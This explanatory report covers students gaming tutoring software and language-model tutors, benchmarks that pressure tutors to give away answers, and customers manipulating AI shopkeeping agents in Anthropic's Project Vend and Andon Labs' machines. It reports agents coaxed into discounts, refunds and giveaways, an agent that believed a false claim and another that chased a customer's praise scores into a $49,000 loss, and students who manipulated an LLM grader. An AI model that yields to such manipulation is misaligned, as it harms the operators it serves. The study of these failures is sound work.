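Gaming can also distort the estimates for other students, because designers fit the four numbers to a whole group's records. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, added simulated gaming to records from 1,709 ASSISTments users and 59 Cognitive Tutor users, then tested three kinds of model that estimate mastery. Random guessing tended to damage the models' predictions most. They simulated the gaming because labelled examples of real gaming are scarce and expensive. Their results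 therefore show which kinds of gaming the models are sensitive to, but not how much real students' gaming damages the predictions.

### Whether students who game learn less

In the 2004 study, Baker and colleagues observed 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, in five classrooms at two suburban schools. The students spent two class periods on a Cognitive Tutor lesson about scatterplots and took tests before and after it. Two observers watched each student in a fixed order for 20 seconds at a time, using peripheral vision, and noted whether the student was working, talking, idle or gaming. They made 563 observations, about eight per student.

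The average score rose from 40% to 71% over the lesson. Students were gaming in only 3% of the observations and chatting about something else in 11%. But students who gamed more tended to score lower on the final test. The correlation was −0.38, about as strong as the correlation of 0.32 between prior knowledge and the final score, and it was still −0.34 after Baker and colleagues controlled for prior knowledge and general achievement. Off-task talk had a weaker correlation with the final score, −0.19, which was not statistically significant.

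Baker and colleagues also compared eight heavy gamers, whom the observers saw gaming more than 10% of the time, with the 53 students they never saw gaming. The heavy gamers averaged 44% on the final test and the non-gamers 78%. This comparison is unfair because the heavy gamers had averaged only 8% on the first test, while the non-gamers had averaged 49%. Baker and colleagues therefore picked out the 24 non-gamers who had scored as low as the heavy gamers on the first test. These students averaged 68% on the final test, 24 percentage points more than the heavy gamers.

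That gap is large, but with eight heavy gamers it was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). The label "heavy gamer" is also rough, because a student observed eight times would pass the 10% line if observers saw gaming once. The study was observational, so something else about these students, such as how easily they gave up, might explain both the gaming and the low scores.

Boredom with mathematics probably doesn't explain the gaming, since the heavy gamers spent about as much time as non-gamers on other off-task behaviour (15% against 14%). Baker and colleagues suggest that these students may care more about finishing than about learning, or that they game on the steps they find hardest. In the second case, even a small amount of gaming could do a lot of harm, because those are the steps where they have most to learn.

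Students who gamed the software more also talked more to the teacher and classmates about the work (a correlation of 0.37). They may have been getting answers from them, which would raise their mastery estimates, as hints do not. Teachers may also have gone over to students they saw gaming. The observers' notes don't show which happened.

### Why estimates of how common gaming is differ so much

The observers in 2004 saw 24% of students gaming at least once. In 2008, Baker and colleagues put the figure at 10–40% across several systems. In *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues ran an automatic detector on the records of 402 American seventh-graders using ASSISTments and found that 94% had gamed at least once.

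These figures differ less than they seem to. The detector flagged 4.6% of Vanacore and colleagues' 20-second clips, not much more than the 3% of observations in 2004. But it had about 224 clips for each student, while the observers had about eight glances, so it had many more chances to catch each student gaming. If every student in the 2004 classrooms had gamed 3% of the time, observers glancing at each one eight times would have caught about 22% of them, close to the actual 24%.

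A long record also gives a detector more chances to be wrong. Over 224 clips, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clips would flag about nine in ten students who never gamed at least once. The share of students who game often is more informative than the share who ever game, and it is similar in the two studies. In the 2004 study, 11% of students gamed more than 10% of the time, and 9% of the ASSISTments students gamed in at least 10% of their clips.

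How often students game also depends on the software. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports typical gaming rates of 3–10% in many studies, but 20–40% in tutors that lead students through a fixed series of steps with hints. It also cites an analysis in which features of the lessons, such as abstract hints and confusing toolbars, explained up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as students' own traits had explained in earlier studies. By contrast, *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system detection robust to context variations* (Huang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which differences between students explained 50% of the variation and differences between problems only 19%. Clearer lessons can probably reduce gaming, but some students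 will game more than others whatever the lesson.

### How detectors work

Tutoring software records what a student did and when, but not why. Some gaming detectors apply rules that experts have written. Vanacore and colleagues used one that researchers built by studying how experts recognise gaming in such records. It treats an answer given after a pause of five seconds or less as a guess, and a student who spends three seconds or less on each hint as searching for the final answer. It also checks whether an answer differs from the previous one by only a character or two. It then looks for 13 patterns, such as three similar answers in a row to the same part of a problem, with the first two wrong.

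Other detectors learn from a sample of students or clips that people have labeled as gaming or not, by finding the features that best predict the labels. In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts* (2005), Baker, Corbett and colleagues describe one that chose among features such as how long an action took and how often the student had made errors on the same skill. They measured its accuracy as the probability that it could tell which of two students was gaming, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.85 on the students and lesson it had learned from, and 0.76 on the next year's students. But a detector trained on the scatterplot lesson scored only 0.55 on a geometry lesson, even though observers had noticed no real difference in how students gamed the two. Rules tend to carry over better between systems, and may also lose less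 accuracy over the years.

Students also invent new tactics. Baker and colleagues saw them teaching each other ways to game the software, which is one reason a detector trained on one year's students may do worse on the next year's.

### Harmful and harmless gaming

The same paper separates students who gamed and learned little from the lesson ("GAMED-HURT") from those who gamed in a different way and did not learn poorly ("GAMED-NOT-HURT"). The distinction matters for judging how serious a problem gaming is, because the 2004 students gamed 88% more often than the 2003 students, yet a smaller share of the gamers among them learned poorly.

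Some behaviour that looks like gaming may help students learn. A student who has no idea how to start can click straight to the last hint and study it as a worked example. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that students sometimes do this. They also cite research in which students who knew little about a step learned more by repeatedly trying wrong answers than by asking for help. A detector that only times clicks cannot distinguish these students, who strictly speaking aren't gaming, from those who copy the answer and move on.

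Baker and colleagues trained a detector to pick out only harmful gaming by giving it examples of students who gamed and learned little. It distinguished these students from other gamers with an accuracy of 0.96. But researchers can't use such a detector to show that gaming harms learning, because they chose the examples partly for poor learning.

Huang and colleagues had the opposite problem when they applied the 13 rules to 129 students using an algebra tutor. The rules flagged 18% of actions, compared with 3.5% and 6.8% in earlier studies. Students with more flagged actions learned about as much as the others (the correlation between flagged actions and learning was −0.02).

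In one version of the tutor, gaming seemed to go with higher scores because of how the lessons were laid out. Some problems used drop-down menus, where quick wrong choices are common, and the rules for detecting gaming flagged far more actions on these problems. The menu problems came in the later units, which stronger students were more likely to reach. The stronger students therefore saw more menus and collected more flags, and they also did better on the final test.

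Huang and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each student with others in the same situation. Their model predicts how often students in general will trigger the detector, given the type of problem, their prior knowledge and how much practice they have had. A student counts as inclined to game only if they trigger the detector more often than predicted. With this correction, the correlation with learning became −0.18, or −0.26 when they used only first attempts. They refined the model partly by checking whether this correlation appeared, which probably makes it look stronger than it is, but the corrected measure also did better than the original detector across all three datasets.

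### What students are thinking when they game

Researchers have often treated gaming as a sign that a student has stopped paying attention. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking ten university students to think aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They divided the records into 117 clips of eight actions each and judged that 39 of them, a third, involved gaming. They also sorted what the students said by whether it showed them taking in information, planning, carrying out a step or noticing an error.

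The students said more when they gamed, averaging 105 words per clip compared with 74 in other clips. Adjusting for how talkative each student was reduced the difference to 18%. They took in information in 46% of the gaming clips and 24% of the others, but planned in 21% of the gaming clips and 27% of the others. When gaming, they tended to go straight from a hint or an error to another attempt, whereas at other times they were more likely to plan first. One student read a hint aloud, wondered what it meant and said, "I'll just put 3204 here."

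Zhang and colleagues conclude that students who game are often thinking, but in ways that don't help them learn. They suggest that tutors should help students plan instead of only making gaming harder. Part of their result may reflect the method. Reading a hint aloud counts as taking in information, so students who click through many hints will tend to score highly on that measure and use more words. The ten students were also paid adult volunteers working in front of a researcher. Baker recalls a colleague whose students stopped gaming in the laboratory when she asked them to, whereas students in classrooms typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

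### Interventions and their results

#### Making answers harder to get

Designers introduced the three levels of hints partly in response to gaming. According to Baker and colleagues in 2004, earlier tutors gave the answer on demand, and students overused this feature. When students learned to click through the levels, some designers removed the final hint, and others made students wait before each new hint.

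Vanacore and colleagues describe an experiment by Murray and VanLehn (2005) that delayed hints by ten seconds and advised students to ask for them only when they really needed them. Students asked for fewer hints, but their overall performance did not change. Students who started with little knowledge may have done better, though the sample was too small to be sure. Baker and colleagues note that some students also found new ways to game the redesigned tutor.

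Restricting hints can also hurt students who don't abuse them. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026), a review, warns that hints giving the exact next step can encourage hint abuse. It also notes that some students avoid asking for help even when they need it. Making hints slower or vaguer might discourage them further.

Vanacore and colleagues measured this trade-off with data from a randomised trial of 1,976 seventh-graders, who used one of four algebra programs in nine weekly half-hour sessions. One group used ASSISTments with immediate hints and feedback. Another group worked on the same problems but could submit only one answer per problem and got hints and feedback only after finishing each set. The other two groups used programs with game features. In *From Here to There!* students transform one expression into another in as few steps as possible, and in *DragonBox*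 they free a dragon from a box by getting the box alone on one side of an equation.

The researchers could observe gaming only in the group with immediate hints. They used those students' earlier test scores and other characteristics to estimate how much each student in the other groups would have gamed with immediate hints. The table shows the estimated effects on the final algebra test, in standard deviations, compared with immediate hints. The last column is for students whose odds of gaming at any moment were about 2.7 times the average.

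| Program | Average student | Student much more inclined to game |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed hints and feedback | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| *From Here to There!* | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| *DragonBox* | +0.08 | +0.12 |

Delaying help set the average student back slightly. It made no difference to students at the level in the last column and would have helped only those even more inclined to game, about 5% of the sample. Imposing the delay on everyone would therefore do more harm than good. The evidence that gamers responded differently is only suggestive, with an estimated 90% probability that the delay's effect was more favorable for students more inclined to game. Vanacore and colleagues suggest withholding immediate help only while a student is gaming, though they warn that this might frustrate some students.

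#### Turning the lesson into a game

Of the two game-like programs, *DragonBox* probably helped students regardless of how inclined they were to game the software, while *From Here to There!* seemed to do nothing for the average student and to set back those more inclined to game it. Vanacore and colleagues think the goals in *From Here to There!* may have been too abstract, since confusion and frustration often lead to gaming. *DragonBox* introduces algebra as a puzzle, with few numbers or symbols at first. But the two programs differ in many other ways, so the trial cannot show which feature made the difference.

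They also describe an earlier experiment by Richey and colleagues (2021) in which adding game features to a tutor, including characters and a story, reduced students' gaming of the tutor and improved their test scores. Statistically, the reduction in gaming accounted for all of the improvement. Game features can therefore work, but a designer can't assume that any particular set will.

#### Responding when a student games

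Because most students game rarely, Baker and colleagues argued in 2004 that a tutor should detect gaming and respond only to the students who do it. In two experiments that Vanacore and colleagues review, students saw graphs of their own behaviour, and gaming fell. Neither experiment measured whether the students learned more.

Baker and others tested a stronger response in 2006. They gave a tutor an animated dog that looked pleased when students made an effort and upset when they gamed. The tutor also gave students extra exercises on the material they had skipped. These students gamed less and learned more than a control group. The exercises may have mattered more than the dog, because a student who copied an answer to save time now had to go back to the same material.

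This is one of the few interventions with evidence of better learning as well as less gaming, but that evidence covers only about a week of lessons. In 2008, Baker and colleagues warned that such systems treat the symptoms of gaming and that students might find ways around them in time. Their own 2004 proposal for an "effort meter", which teachers could see and use in grading, shows how this could happen. They admitted that the meter would reward students for trying to learn "or at least persuading the software" that they were trying. A student who knew the 13 rules could avoid triggering several of them by waiting six seconds before each guess.

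## How students use language-model tutors to get answers

The tutors in the previous section follow steps that designers wrote in advance, and they reveal only the answers to their own problems, one step at a time. With a language-model tutor, students can type whatever they like. They can paste in a whole assignment, ask for the answer, and ask again in different words if the tutor offers a hint instead. A language model can write out a full solution to a problem from any source, including homework that counts towards a grade.

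Free conversation also makes progress harder to measure. A mastery estimate needs a series of answers that software can mark right or wrong. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that in a conversation, the evidence of what a student knows is somewhere in ordinary prose. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) found that nine of the ten recent papers they examined, all of which tested such systems with real students, relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own reports of how much they had learned. Other studies count messages, or score practice problems that students solve with the tutor's help.

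Message counts, homework marks and satisfaction ratings can all rise when students learn nothing. Suppose one student pastes eight homework problems into the tutor in separate messages and copies out the solutions. She sends eight messages, gets full marks and is probably pleased with the tutor. A classmate asks one question about the method, then does the problems himself and gets two wrong. He has probably learned more, but she scores higher on all three measures. She isn't trying to raise her message count and may not know that anyone keeps one. The numbers rise because she uses the tutor to finish her homework.

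### What students ask for

Kobler and colleagues analysed 12,650 messages from 500 conversations, 100 with each of five tools. Four were optional tutors meant to guide students with questions and hints. The fifth, StudyChat, was an ordinary AI assistant in a computer science course that encouraged students to use it for all their coursework. The researchers used GPT-5, a language model, to classify each student message as exploring an idea or seeking a solution. With the optional tutors, students mainly sought solutions in 66.5% of conversations and mainly explored ideas in 15.5%. With StudyChat, the figures were 92% and 2%.

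Answer-seeking is a broad category here. One of the optional tools gave medical sciences students past exam questions to practise on. It had the lowest exploration score of the five tools, although students who asked it for questions were using it as intended.

Kobler and colleagues also measured how students reacted when a tutor tried to guide them:

resistance = (refusals + 0.5 × evasions) / attempts at guidance.

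Students refuse a hint by asking outright for the answer or showing frustration, and evade it by ignoring it or rewording the question to get around it. An evasion counts half as much as a refusal. If a tutor gives ten hints and a student follows six, ignores three and once demands the answer, the student's resistance is (1 + 3 × 0.5)/10 = 0.25. The average was 0.23 for the optional tutors and 0.22 for StudyChat. At that level, students accepted more of the guidance than they refused or evaded, though Kobler and colleagues call this systematic avoidance.

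Two of the tutors served the same biochemistry students, one after the other. The earlier one, DrMattTabolism, gave answers when students pressed for them, and student resistance averaged 0.16. The later one, DrNucleicAlice, withheld them until students showed signs of understanding, and resistance rose to 0.33. Engagement also rose, from 0.35 to 0.72, but that measure gives most weight to the length of a conversation, so a student who has to ask four times for an answer can look more engaged than one who gets it at once. The stricter rules may not explain all of the increase in resistance, because students used the later tutor closer to their final exams.

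The stricter tutor was instructed to give hints to a student who was stuck, and to explain the answer if she was still stuck. So even this tutor would eventually give the answer to anyone who kept claiming to be stuck, much as older tutors do when students click through their hints. It's hard to tell from a transcript which students really were stuck.

Students also used the optional tools mostly when exams were close. DrNucleicAlice had 59.7% of its semester's use in a single exam week, and even the most evenly used optional tool had 41% of its use in one week. StudyChat, which students could use for their weekly assignments, had no such peaks. Heavy use before an exam might be sensible revision or last-minute cramming, and the total number of messages in a semester doesn't show which.

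The evidence that students copied homework is weaker. Kobler and colleagues report that students often pasted in assignment questions word for word, but the researchers read a sample of the conversations and found no sign of dependence on assignments in 81% of them. For the tool with past exam questions, their software flagged 72% of conversations as assignment-related, while human readers flagged 7%. The software could not distinguish practice from copying, which is also a problem for the click-based detectors in older tutors.

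Gaming is easier to recognise when a language model grades the work. Kobler and colleagues cite a course with more than 1,000 students in which a language model graded assignments. Some students manipulated the model into printing particular text and so got high scores without meeting the grading criteria.

### How much help the assistant gives

A student who asks for an answer may still get a hint, so Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, studied the assistant's responses. They classified 14,637 responses to 203 students on a university course in artificial intelligence. The responses come from StudyChat, one of Kobler and colleagues' five tools, so the study examines that tool more closely but does not provide independent evidence. The assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, and its only instruction was to be helpful.

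| What the response did | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Gave a complete solution that the student could use directly | 55.2% |
| Explained an approach that the student still had to apply | 40.3% |
| Pointed to a relevant idea or the location of an error | 0.3% |
| Asked the student to reason or try | 2.0% |
| Gave no real help with the task | 2.2% |

The software probably underestimated the share of complete solutions. In 300 responses that Lee and colleagues also labelled by hand, it mistook 57 solutions for explanations but only nine explanations for solutions.

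After receiving a complete solution, students most often asked the assistant to write something else (29.7% of the time). After receiving an explanation, they most often asked a question about a concept (40.5%). Explanations may encourage curiosity, or students who are already curious may ask for explanations. The pattern persisted when Lee and colleagues compared only students who had made the same broad type of request, but those students could still differ in many other ways.

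The course also had three exams that students took without the assistant. After Lee and colleagues allowed for earlier results and the kinds of messages students sent, the amount of help a student usually got explained only one or two percentage points more of the variation in exam scores, and none of these increases was statistically significant. This doesn't show that complete solutions are harmless, because nearly everyone received a lot of help, leaving few students to compare them with. Grades on the assignments, where students could use the assistant, weren't useful for the comparison because too many were close to the maximum.

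### Satisfaction, engagement and practice scores

To see what satisfaction ratings measure, Kobler and colleagues analyzed 100 conversations from writing courses at a Korean university, where students had rated ChatGPT's responses from 1 to 5. The correlation between satisfaction and how exploratory a conversation was was only −0.02, so students were about equally happy whether they explored ideas or collected answers. Satisfaction was also unrelated to engagement, resistance and dependence on assignments. The result shows that ratings are a poor guide to how students use a tutor, although a sample of 100 could miss a weak link. Nobody tested what these students had learned, so the result doesn't directly show that satisfied students learn less.

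Students can fail to notice real gains in their learning too. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which students without AI answered 56.3% of test questions correctly after studying. Access to AI raised this by 7.2 percentage points but did not change how much students thought they knew. Some of the gain may not be learning, because students with access were more likely to break the rules on one of the tests.

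Engagement often goes with better results, but keen students tend to practise more with whatever they have. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 pupils in Arizona who had access to an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less. The study was not randomised, so the regular users might have done just as well without the tutor.

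Practice scores seem like better evidence because they record correct work. Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared them with exam scores in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a guarded tutor based on the same model, which had teachers' notes on the problems and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A third group had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without help. The table compares each AI group with the group that had no AI.

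| | Practice score, with help | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The practice scores made the ordinary chatbot look helpful when it had done harm. They also made the guarded tutor look like a huge success, although its users did no better on the exam than students who had practised alone. A school that judged the two tools by practice scores would have picked the better one, but would have greatly overestimated how much either of them taught.

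Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. Comparing the two versions supports this, because both used the same model and the harm largely disappeared when the tutor withheld answers. However, the guarded tutor also had the teachers' notes, which may have improved its help and so explain part of the difference.

### What the 2026 trials show about gaming

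Randomised trials published in 2026 reached very different results. Most of them don't provide enough evidence to attribute the good results to sound design and the bad ones to students who extracted answers.

Suppose pupils use a language-model tutor in sessions led by their teachers, and their mathematics scores rise. The scores alone can't show whether the teachers left the pupils little chance to seek ready-made answers from the tutor, or whether the pupils sought them and learned something anyway.

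*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in mathematics used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The researchers recorded pupils' messages to the tutor as well as their scores. Scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly what earlier research would predict for the same practice without the tutor.

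In the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched pupils' messages to their exercises. Of the pupils they could match, 96% had written to Khanmigo at least once, so a company could truthfully report near-universal use. But the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote when Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically.

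They also sorted the messages by type:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in reply to the tutor's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a ready-made request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off the subject, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Some pupils clearly tried to get answers from the tutor. But requests for the answer were only part of a category that made up an eighth of all messages, so they can't be the main reason for the small gains. The short replies might be guesses, or they might be normal responses to the tutor's short questions. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main problem was that most pupils ignored the tutor.

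Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, with 2,379 students, to offer an AI tutor or not (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. Across all courses it lowered them by 0.29, but this result was only marginally significant. Students with access also took part much less in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions.

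About 74% of requests to the tutor sought information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% sought feedback on the student's own work. The first category includes legitimate questions about the course, so not all of these requests were attempts to extract answers. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) notes the study's finding that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the tutor, and that about 40% of those had just one session.

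Answer-seeking can't explain most of the difference in grades, if the difference is real. If the tutor harmed only the 15% of students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by 0.29/0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations, to lower the overall average by 0.29. That would move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3%. Students might have put less effort into a course because they knew help was available. With only 30 instructors, chance differences in how they taught and graded could also matter. Bartanen doubts that the tutor caused such large effects.

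The Maryland trial also provides little evidence about tutors that withhold answers. Instructors could choose a mode that guided students instead of answering directly, but only two had it switched on at the end of term. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a better result from a trial in which instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes, with gains of 0.32 standard deviations on exams. Students mostly took these exams on paper and under supervision, so the gains are good evidence of learning, but they aren't evidence about gaming.

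Students' results on a measure can also improve without more learning, even when nobody has shown that they gamed it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in the same Tennessee district. Some pupils had to meet a mastery rule before moving on, and some had AI help. The mastery rule increased the number of pupils who got three answers right in a row, but on its own it did not improve scores on a test a week later. Combining the rule with AI help produced the most encouraging test results, though the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the pupils had practised.

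### When asking for the answer is good study

A full solution can serve as a worked example for a student who has no idea how to start, as the last hint in an older tutor can. A tutor that only asks guiding questions may waste her time, and she would be right to resist it.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly divided 334 university students into three groups to prepare for an exam, with rewards for doing well. One group had only a textbook, another could use an AI tutor after first reading on their own, and the third could use the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait, which surprised Fischer and colleagues because many people worry that early access discourages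 thinking.

The Turkish students with an ordinary chatbot also had free access, and they did worse. The two experiments differed in many ways, including the students' ages and subjects, and perhaps also in what students wanted from the tutor. Fischer and colleagues' students were studying for an exam, so a finished answer was useful to them only if they understood it, whereas in a practice session a finished answer is enough to complete the task.

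The same request can help a student study or help her avoid studying, depending on what she does next. Two students might both ask for the solution to a quadratic equation. One covers it up and solves the equation again from memory, while the other copies it into her homework. Their conversations with the tutor are identical, so no analysis of the transcripts can tell the students apart. Testing both on a similar equation, without help, probably would.

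### Benchmarks that score tutors on withholding answers

Tests with students are slow, so developers also use benchmarks, fixed sets of test conversations that they can run on any model. Early benchmarks mostly checked whether a model could solve problems correctly. But a model that solves problems well may teach badly, because the most direct way to be correct is to give the student the whole solution. Newer benchmarks therefore score how a tutor responds, including whether it finds the student's mistake and whether it reveals too much of the solution.

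Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *SAFETUTORS*. In one example, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A good tutor would suggest putting 2 into the equation to check. If the tutor instead replies that x is 5 and shows every step, the answer is correct and clear, but harmful by their standard because it leaves the student nothing to do.

The benchmark has 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In each conversation, the student starts with an ordinary problem and gradually pushes the tutor towards bad teaching. Across 11 models, Hazra and colleagues found what they call pedagogical failures in 17.7% of single questions and 77.8% of longer conversations. Most of the models had at most 72 billion parameters, which is fairly small by current standards, so newer systems may do better. Even so, the gap suggests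 that a tutor can pass a test of single questions and still give in to a student who keeps pushing.

These percentages don't estimate how often tutors fail in ordinary use. Hazra and colleagues generated the student messages and chose them to provoke failures, whereas most of the Tennessee pupils hardly argued with their tutor. A real student, unlike a scripted one, can also paste the question into another chatbot if the tutor refuses to give the answer. The tutor then passes the benchmark even though the student has avoided the work.

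Withholding answers is only a proxy for teaching well. Scoring tutors on it would give a perfect score to one that never gave useful help and penalize one that showed a lost beginner a worked example. Khanmigo withheld answers as its designers intended, but the Tennessee results showed no evidence that this added to what pupils learned from practice.

A benchmark can measure learning directly if it includes students. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutoring, human tutoring or none, and compared how much they improved on material from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. It found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, meaning within 0.25 standard deviations of each other. A model that only looks like a good tutor is less likely to pass this kind of test, but the test takes longer and needs new students for each new model. It may also miss the students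 most likely to use a tutor just to get answers. Kobler and colleagues warn that controlled studies usually recruit motivated volunteers, not exhausted students with a deadline.

Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues examined, 76 offered evidence about teaching quality or something stronger, but only ten measured whether people learned. Just one tested whether students retained what they had learned or could apply it to new problems.

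## How users learn to exploit digital assistants

A customer who coaxes a discount out of a shop's automated assistant takes money from the shop and has good reason to try again, whereas a student who coaxes answers out of a tutor mainly harms her own learning. Some assistants run on language models trained to be helpful, and users can find out which requests these models will grant. Others follow a fixed rule, such as refunding every order under $20 without an inspection, which users can work out from a few responses.

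Typing a false claim into a chat costs almost nothing, and an assistant that replies at once lets the user try again at once. Suppose an assistant wrongly grants 1% of unreasonable requests. A person who makes one such request will almost always fail. But if 70 people make five separate attempts each, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁵⁰ ≈ 97%.

Whoever succeeds can then tell the other 69 what worked. The same software may serve every customer, so a request that works once will probably work again, whereas a trick that fools one cashier may not fool another. A company that tested this assistant on single requests would find it 99% reliable, but could still lose a lot of stock in its first week.

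### A simulated shop and a real one

The best-documented case began as a simulation. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave language models $500 and a vending machine to run. Each model had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. Backlund and Petersson run Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems by putting them in charge of small businesses.

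Another language model wrote the suppliers' emails, but the customers were simulated by a formula and could not ask for a discount. The formula gave each product a reference price and usual daily sales, and cut sales as the price rose. For example, if a drink normally sold ten a day at $2 and demand fell by 2% for each 1% rise in price, charging $2.20 would reduce sales to eight. The formula also adjusted for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products, and added random noise.

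The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,217.93 over five runs. One person who tried the same task for five hours finished with $844.05. Excluding the $500 they started with, the model gained about $1,718 and the person $344. Much of the model's gain was unsold stock, which the score counted at its wholesale price. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more than $500 in cash.

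The real shop opened in 2025 in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a report from June 2025, covers about a month of trading. The shopkeeper, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. Its customers were Anthropic's staff, who could message it on Slack, a workplace chat service.

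The staff soon talked the agent into handing out discount codes, and many other customers then used those discounts to bring down prices it had already quoted them. The agent also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal that had become an office craze. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of customers were staff, the agent agreed with the criticism and announced that it would drop discount codes. It was offering them again within days, Anthropic reports, and the shop lost money.

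PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that Petersson blames the human customers for most of the difference between the real shop's results and the simulation's. He may be right, but the comparison can't establish it. The real shop used a different model from the one that did best in the simulation, and many of its losses involved no manipulation. The agent passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Its largest loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid, and customers could have accepted those prices without misleading it.

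The simulation could not have revealed the discount problem, because the simulated customers had no way to ask for a discount. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have given one to any of them who asked.

### A supervisor that cut discounts

Anthropic published its second report on the shop, also called *Project Vend*, in December 2025. The agent now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for its stock and could collect payment before placing an order. A second AI agent, with the title of chief executive, supervised it and set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss.

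After the supervisor arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A discount gives up part of the price, whereas a refund gives up all of it. A shop can therefore hit a target for discounts and lose more money than before, as in this invented week of sales at $10 each:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts of $2 | 50, costing $100 | 10, costing $20 |
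| Refunds of $10 | 5, costing $50 | 15, costing $150 |
| Total given up | $150 | $170 |

In the example, discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, as they did in the real shop, and the total loss rises. Anthropic reports only how the number of concessions changed, not their value, so the real total could have risen or fallen. The shop's finances improved and weeks with a loss became rare, but Anthropic suggests that this may have happened despite the supervisor. It gives more credit to a simple procedure that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

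The supervisor was also lenient. It refused more than 100 requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the supervisor and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many weaknesses.

It isn't clear whether customers caused the shift from discounts to refunds. They may have learned to ask for refunds instead, or the supervisor may have preferred to grant them. Some of the refunds may have been fair, since a shop that sells more will have more genuine complaints.

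Anthropic says its staff, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price. In a vote on a name for the supervisor, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a certain name. The agent believed this, and eventually announced that a member of staff had become the real chief executive. A count of discounts would not have included any of this. Part of the 80% fall may even reflect customers' boredom with discounts, in which case the figure overstates how much harder the agent had become to persuade.

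### When a customer supplies the measure

Andon Labs put similar machines in other offices, and its *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven of these machines, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. The offices belonged to AI companies and related firms. Their staff enjoyed trying to fool the agents, and usually tried several times a day at each site. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in to help.

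At one site, a customer asked the agent to put scores for trust and business in every message. The agent then seemed to prioritize these scores over profit. During a promotion in which everything sold for $1, it offered $50 store credits at that price, and a customer bought 1,000 of them. The agent praised him, gave him ten out of ten on both scores, and let him use some of the credit to pay for the purchase. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000.

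The owner measured the agent by profit, but a customer introduced a second measure by giving it scores. The customer may not have planned this, since the scores could have begun as a joke. They still made the agent easier to exploit, because a generous deal now earned immediate praise, while its cost would appear only later.

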